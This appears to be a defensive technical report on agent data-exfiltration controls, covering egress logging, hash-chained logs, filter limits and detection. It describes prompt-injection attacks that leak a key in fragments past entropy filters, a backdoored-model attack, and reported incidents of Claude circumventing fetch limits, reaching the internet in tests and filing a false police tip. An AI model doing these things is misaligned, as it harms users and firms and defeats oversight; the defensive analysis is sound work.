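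Checking visibility in a browser can take much longer. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page so that its scripts could finish adding text. At that rate, an agent comparing accounting programs across 40 pages would wait 20 minutes, unless it loaded several pages at once. A developer can shorten the wait, but text that arrives later will be missing or unchecked. An agent that already works inside a browser has to load the page anyway, so the check adds less time.

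Shorter pages also save time and money. Plain text caused far fewer failures than HTML in the page-format experiment. Nikolić and colleagues found that masking made about 15% of tasks cheaper, which they attribute to less clutter on the page.

Visibility checks can remove words that people can read. Suppose a payment company prints its late fees in pale grey at the bottom of a page. A bookkeeper could read them, but a strict contrast limit would delete them before the agent wrote its summary. A seller could choose pale text so that agents overlook unfavourable terms. None of the studies here measured how often this happens.

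### Costs in facts and labels

Stripping also removes facts that appear only in a page's structured data. Without a publication date, for example, the agent might recommend a tax guide that is three years old. Software can still pass on a date or price after checking its format, but an author field can contain any text, so the agent may have to do without the author's name.

Some security tools rely on the fields that stripping removes. Koide and colleagues' phishing defence uses the title and selected meta tags to identify the company a page appears to represent, then compares the page's domain with that company's known domains. A firm that uses such a tool should run it on the original page, separately from the agent that holds private data.

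Losing accessibility labels does the most damage to agents that operate websites, because many of them receive the page as an accessibility tree, a list of its buttons, links and fields with their labels. Nikolić and colleagues note that OpenAI asks site owners to add such labels so that its Atlas browser can use their pages more reliably. Villa and colleagues' software also uses labels, such as "Customer Reviews", to find where strangers' text begins. Deleting every label would therefore weaken this defence as well as the agent.

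Labels also seem to be a relatively poor hiding place. In Guo and Wei's test without any defence, attacks succeeded less often in labels than in the other four hiding places. Keeping short labels on the controls is therefore worth the small risk for an agent that fills in forms.

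## What should an egress log record, and can it reveal a leak?

Metadata stripping will miss some planted instructions, and some data will leave through hosts that the allowlist permits. The egress log may then be the firm's only way to detect a leak. A good log can reveal most leaks to unfamiliar hosts and some through approved ones, but usually only after the data has gone.

### What each entry needs

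A complete log entry combines records from the tool-call handler and the egress proxy, because each has information about the request that the other lacks.

| Field | Use in an investigation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Puts requests in order | Proxy |
| Session | Groups the requests from one conversation | Handler |
| User | Identifies whose files and passwords the agent could read | Handler |
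| Tool call | Links the request to the model output that caused it | Handler |
| Full address | Shows the host and any data in the path or query | Handler, or a proxy that decrypts |
| Method | Helps to separate downloads from uploads | Handler, or a proxy that decrypts |
| Redirect chain | Lists every address on the way to the last one | Handler, or a proxy that decrypts |
| Resolved IP address | Identifies the machine, even if the name later points elsewhere | Proxy |
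| Bytes sent | Limits how much data could have left | Proxy |
| Allow or deny | Separates blocked attempts from possible leaks | Proxy |
| Policy version | Identifies the rules in force at the time | Proxy |
| Pages read earlier | Narrows the search for a planted instruction | Handler |

An egress log should record the full redirect chain, which is easy to leave out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A log that kept only the first address would list the shortening service and omit the site Claude reached.

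The log should also record a fingerprint of each request's credential, such as a keyed hash. In a case like the Cowork incident, only the credential distinguishes a thief's upload from the firm's own.

The proxy doesn't receive the name of the person who asked for a summary, so the firm needs a way to match the two records. One option is to give each session its own proxy login, so that connections from the agent's scripts also identify the session. A script can open many connections during one tool call, and their times then help show which call started them.

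The proxy should log the address and whether it allowed the request before forwarding it, then add the byte count afterwards. If it logged everything at the end, a crash could lose the only evidence of a request that had already been sent. The firm must also decide what the proxy does when the log is full or unreachable. Refusing all requests is safer for an agent that holds secrets, but it means that a full disk stops everyone's work.

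### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If an agent can run code and its account can change the log, a planted instruction that makes the agent leak a key can also make it delete the evidence. The proxy should therefore send each entry to a separate machine, using an account that can add entries but can't edit or remove them.

An intruder or a dishonest employee might still get into that machine. Hash chaining makes their changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. The logging software computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

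*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ᵢ)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone alters the third of six entries, its recorded code no longer matches. Replacing that code alone doesn't hide the change, because the fourth code depends on the third, and so on through the sixth.

Someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every code, or cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter valid chain. The firm can detect both by copying the latest code and entry number to another system every few minutes. Only changes to entries written since the last copy would go unnoticed.

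The chain can't make a log complete or accurate. It doesn't reveal requests that bypassed the proxy, and it preserves false entries along with true ones.

### One leak in six lines

In this variation on the bookkeeper's leak, the agent has again read the settings file with the payment key before the bookkeeper pastes a link to an article. The firm is still testing its allowlist, so version 7 of the policy marks unlisted hosts but lets requests through. Afterwards, the log has six entries for the session, all of them GET requests marked "unlisted, allowed":

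| Line | Time | Address | Bytes sent | Read earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | `https://short.example/n30`, then `https://invoice-tips.example/net-30` | 1,240 | Settings file |
| 2 | 10:02:19 | `https://font-check.example/v?p=K7QM` | 618 | Settings file, article |
| 3 | 10:02:21 | `https://font-check.example/v?p=2XTR` | 618 | Settings file, article |
| 4 | 10:02:22 | `https://font-check.example/v?p=9BWD` | 618 | Settings file, article |
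| 5 | 10:02:24 | `https://font-check.example/v?p=4HLP` | 618 | Settings file, article |
| 6 | 10:02:25 | `https://font-check.example/v?p=6VZN` | 618 | Settings file, article |

An investigator could reconstruct the leak like this:

1. The bookkeeper asked for a summary of one article. Line 1 is enough for that, so the other five requests need an explanation.
2. The redirect in line 1 shows that the article came from `invoice-tips.example`. The bookkeeper saw only the short link.
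3. The requests to `font-check.example` began eight seconds after the agent fetched the article. Older entries show that none of the firm's agents had contacted that host before.
4. The value in the query changes each time. Joined in order, the five values match the 20-character payment key in the settings file.
5. A saved copy of the article has an instruction in a visible paragraph, which the stripper kept.
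6. The policy version explains why the proxy let the requests out.

The firm can now cancel the key, start enforcing its allowlist and ask the payment company whether anyone has used the key. The order of events alone wouldn't prove that the article caused the leak, because an instruction the bookkeeper pasted or a tampered model could have produced the same five lines. The saved article makes those explanations much less likely.

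If a script had made these requests and the proxy hadn't decrypted them, the log would contain only the time, host name, IP address, rough size and decision for lines 2 to 6. It would show connections to `short.example` and `invoice-tips.example`, but not that one led to the other. The investigator would know that the agent had contacted an odd host five times, but not what it had sent. Twenty characters are too few to stand out in the byte counts. The firm would have to replace every secret the agent had read during the session, because any of them might have been in those requests.

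### Why filters miss a split key

A filter that checks one request at a time would probably have passed all five pieces. Many such filters look for random-looking text by measuring its entropy, which depends on how evenly a string uses its characters:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the string taken up by the character *i*. Entropy is highest when every character is different. Each share in a string of *n* characters is then 1/*n*, and the formula gives *H* = log₂ *n*. A short string therefore can't have high entropy, however random it is:

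| Characters in the string | Highest possible entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 3.46 |
| 16 | 4.00 |
| 17 | 4.09 |
| 20 | 4.32 |

Lan and colleagues set their filter to block any value in an address that was longer than 10 characters and had entropy above 4.0. A four-character piece of a key meets neither condition. Lowering the entropy threshold wouldn't help, because the fragment `K7QM` has the same entropy as the word `june`. Any string of four different characters has an entropy of exactly 2.

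The filter can miss even whole secrets. It checks values of 11 to 16 characters, but their entropy can never exceed 4.0. A random key of 20 letters and digits usually repeats a few characters, and about one in three repeats enough to score 4.0 or less. Lan and colleagues put the entropy of typical keys at 4.5 to 5.5, but even 4.5 requires at least 23 characters. The made-up 20-character key in their worked example contains 16 different characters and has an entropy of only 3.85.

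The keyword filter would have caught that key because it contains words on the filter's list, but none of the key's four-character pieces contains a listed word. Both filters' zero leak rates come from tests with whole keys, so they don't contradict this arithmetic.

### Adding up requests

Lan and colleagues propose looking at requests together and limiting the rate in each session, though they tested neither idea. The simplest version is a running total for each session and destination:

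total(*s*, *d*) = the number of characters that the model composed in all requests from session *s* to destination *d*

The count leaves out addresses that the software got from the user or a search, because the model didn't write them. If the proxy also ignores the fixed parts of the address, the example's total for `font-check.example` rises by four with each request, from 4 to 20.

Suppose the proxy refuses any request that would take the total for an unlisted host above 10 characters. It lets out the first two pieces and blocks the third. The thief has eight characters of the key and still needs the other 12, which hold about 71 bits, far too many to guess. If the firm computes the total only when someone reviews the log, the rule detects the leak but doesn't stop it.

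A thief can use a different host for each piece, or collect the pieces from several sessions. The firm can respond with more totals:

- one for each session across all destinations
- one for each registered domain, so that its subdomains count together
- one for each destination across all sessions

It also needs to count requests, since an agent can leak data through its choice among existing pages without composing any characters at all.

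A limit tight enough to protect a 20-character key would also stop some ordinary work almost immediately. An agent comparing accounting programs, for example, may send a search engine hundreds of characters of questions. The firm therefore has to set looser limits for destinations it knows and trusts. Even a generous limit can stop the agent from uploading a customer list, but a short login code may fit under almost any limit the firm could tolerate.

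The software can also join the values from successive requests and search the result for the firm's known secrets. This would find the key in the six-line example, but it can miss a key that the model has encoded or sent out of order.

### False alarms on a busy day

Lan and colleagues ran their agent 120 times on harmless pages and counted only requests to the attacker's server, whose address they knew. They saw none, and they describe egress as a signal with very little noise. But a firm monitoring egress has to judge requests to hosts nobody has classified, and many harmless tasks lead to unfamiliar hosts.

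The sample would be small even if the test had been a fair one. The calculation for the allowlist's 30 runs without a leak also works for 120 runs without a false alarm. The highest false-alarm rate *f* that they leave reasonably open is:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

So 120 clean runs are compatible with a false alarm in one session out of 40.

Real leaks are presumably much rarer than that. The next table assumes a million sessions, 10 of which contain a leak, and a detector that catches 9 of the 10:

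| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real leaks among the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 25,000 | 9 in 25,009, or 0.04% |
| 0.4% | About 4,000 | 9 in 4,009, or 0.2% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 in 109, or 8% |

The middle rate is the share of harmless commands that Claude Code's auto mode blocks. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 445 alerts for each real leak. The rate per session could be higher, because a session may contain dozens of commands.

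Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026, after Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models read and wrote. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and no others of similar severity.

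That is 2.3 million flagged transcripts for each incident. The first stage was deliberately broad and not meant as an alarm, but no human team could have read everything it flagged. It is sensible to check egress logs in two stages as well, first with a test that takes little compute and then with a more careful one. The second stage will also make mistakes, and no one knows how many incidents it missed in this case.

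An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of sessions in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a group of transcripts from other sessions with internet access, including one from January 2026 that Anthropic found only in August. An egress log would have made the search easier because it lists the sessions that connected to outside machines, so nobody has to infer them from transcripts.

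A firm can reduce false alarms by setting alerts for events that rarely happen in legitimate work. If an agent needs only two hosts, a request to a third is worth investigating, although some Qwen agents have contacted invented addresses without any attacker involved. The firm can also put a fake access key in the agent's settings file. No legitimate task uses that key, so an outbound request containing it is strong evidence of a leak. If a thief takes the key out in pieces and then tries to log in with it, the failed login raises the alarm instead.

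### Leaks that look like searches

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) demonstrates an attack called Back-Reveal, which leaks data without needing a malicious web page. Zhang and Pei trained three open-weight models to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by certain ordinary words in a user's question. Once triggered, the model looked up the user's stored details and sent them to the attacker's server in a request that resembled a search.

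The backdoor worked on more than 94% of the questions meant to trigger it. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a firm that downloaded one of the models would probably notice nothing wrong in routine testing.

Zhang and Pei then tested two content filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which check retrieved text before the model reads it. The share of the attacker's replies that reached the model, after a ranking step and then a filter, depended on what the replies contained:

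| Attacker's reply | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Relevant information and an open request for personal details | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| The same request, disguised as relevant information | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters detected many of the open requests but few of the disguised ones. In the first row, they examined only the reply, which contained nothing suspicious because the stolen data was in the agent's outgoing request. The results are good evidence against relying on filters for incoming text, but they aren't evidence that an egress log would miss the leak, since Zhang and Pei didn't test any check on outgoing requests.

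The log should list the private files and stored memories that the agent read, as well as the web pages. In the Back-Reveal attack, the agent looks up a memory and then sends an outbound request. An investigator who had only the list of pages read before that request would search them for a planted instruction and find none. Helpful assistants often follow the same sequence for good reasons, such as checking a user's home city before searching for a restaurant. The sequence is therefore a useful lead in an investigation, but using it as an alert would cause many false alarms.

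Zhang and Pei recommend checking outgoing requests for long, unreadable strings and for data taken from memory, and setting quotas for each tool. They also recommend requiring special permission for an agent to read private memory and contact an arbitrary host in the same task. This restriction doesn't depend on recognising the stolen data, so encoding or splitting the data wouldn't help an attacker.

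### Can a log show a leak through an approved call?

Lan and colleagues treat network traffic as "ground truth" about whether an agent has leaked data. Anthropic's engineers take almost the opposite view of logs. They write that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call, and "There's no after-the-fact signal to find."

The two statements describe different situations. Lan and colleagues knew the secret, owned the receiving server and chose a host that no firm would approve, so every request that arrived there was a leak. Anthropic has in mind an agent that uses a permitted tool to contact a permitted service. What an investigator can find depends on the route:

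| Route | What a detailed log contains |
|---|---|
| An unlisted host, with readable traffic | The secret, or pieces of it |
| An unlisted host, with encrypted traffic | An unfamiliar host and the size of each request |
| A listed host, with the thief's credential | A credential that the firm never issued |
| A listed host, with the firm's credential | An ordinary request |
| An image that the user's browser loads | Nothing, because the request didn't pass through the proxy |

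Anthropic's claim holds for the fourth route. If the agent copies a customer list into a shared document that strangers can open, the host, method and credential are all normal. The firm would have to get the document's contents and sharing settings from the service that stores it. Even then, it might not suspect anything until the data turned up elsewhere.

The claim is too strong for the third route. In the Cowork incident, the attacker's key differed from the session's own token, and Anthropic's fix depends on that difference. A log with credential fingerprints would have recorded the difference too, while a log of destinations alone would have listed only Anthropic's own API.

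Anthropic expects little from logs, so it prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and catches only some attacks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that monitors internal testing live for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, the system blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

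A log entry can only help the firm respond to a leak, not prevent it as a live check can. But the firm can flag far more in its log than it blocks, because a false alarm there takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while one in a live check ends somebody's legitimate task.

### A false police tip that took ten weeks to find

A log is of little use until someone reads it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives the latter date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

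Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On a page about a murder case, the model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it had seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

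The tip did no known harm to the investigation because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records after Anthropic told them about it. The record had existed for more than two months, but nobody had a reason to look for it.

No private data left in this case, but a leak through a web form could go unnoticed in the same way. An alert for every form submission would have flagged the tip, but probably many harmless submissions too, since the model's job was to carry out tasks on websites. A rule that blocked form submissions during the test, or held those to police and government sites for review, would have given reviewers less to check.

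After finding these and other unintended actions, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these." The company has built tools that blocked every case in its report in tests. Such testing is necessary, but it covers only cases that Anthropic had already found. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure and argued that outsiders should verify such systems independently. Outside auditors could use a firm's egress logs for this, provided that the firm can't secretly edit them.

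### Logs that hold secrets

A log of full URLs contains every secret an agent has leaked through a URL, along with search terms, clients' names and perhaps medical details. A thief who breaks into the log can steal hundreds of keys instead of one. The firm should encrypt the log, limit who can read it and record each time someone opens it.

The firm could replace the values in each address with hashes, but a plain hash doesn't hide short text. A string of four letters and digits has only 62⁴, or about 14.8 million, possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. A keyed hash prevents this, as long as the key is on another system. Investigators can then check whether a known value appears in the log, but they can't join unknown pieces and read the result. As a compromise, the firm could keep the original addresses, encrypted, for a short time and the hashed version for longer.

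It is hard to decide how long to keep egress logs. Deleting them after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in a case like the police tip, and deleting them after six months would have destroyed the evidence of an incident like the one from January 2026 that Anthropic found in August. But keeping logs longer leaves more personal data for a thief to steal, and European data protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. A firm can delete paths and queries early and keep times, hosts, sizes and decisions for longer, so that a late investigation can still find where the agent sent something, though not what it sent.

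### Machines that security software can't see into

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious programs and files. This software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that runs Claude Cowork's code, because the isolation that separates the agent from the rest of the computer also blocks the security software. The entire virtual machine appears as a single process.

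Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork after the fact, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring. It advises other developers to plan early for security teams' questions about this. A proxy outside the virtual machine can still record traffic as it leaves. However, the proxy can't identify which program inside sent a request unless something in the machine reports it, and a program that has taken over the machine could falsify that report.

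### Log entries that contain instructions

Firms increasingly use AI agents to read their logs, and much of the text in an egress log comes from outside the firm. An attacker can put an instruction in a web address, page title or redirect for the firm's security agent to read. Anthropic's staff worried about the same risk with the attack prompt they shared on Slack.

The log should store each value in its own field and convert line breaks to visible codes, so that an address can't create a false entry. The software can give the security agent counts, times and host names by default, and the raw text only when an investigation needs it. Like any other agent that reads untrusted text, this agent needs limits. It should have no open web access and no permission to edit the log, since its context may contain thousands of leaked secrets.

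### Standards and legal duties

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and it lets tools from different companies read the same records. Cowork exports its logs in OpenTelemetry's transmission format, OTLP. OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions, or agreed names for the fields in these records. The conventions for web requests are stable and cover the full address, the method and the server. Those for generative AI cover agents and tool calls, with fields for the conversation, the tool's name and each call's identifier.

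In 2025 the generative AI conventions were still marked as in development, so field names could change between versions. They left prompts, answers and tool arguments out of the record by default because these may contain sensitive data, but an investigator may need the arguments to find a leaked key. A firm that adopts the conventions also has to decide how to record the policy version, the allow or deny decision and the pages read before each request.

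The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that only summarises articles for a bookkeeper would not normally be covered. The rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

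For most high-risk systems, the Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it doesn't list fields such as the destination address or the number of bytes sent. A provider could therefore keep a lawful record of an agent's decisions that is little help in tracing a leaked key.
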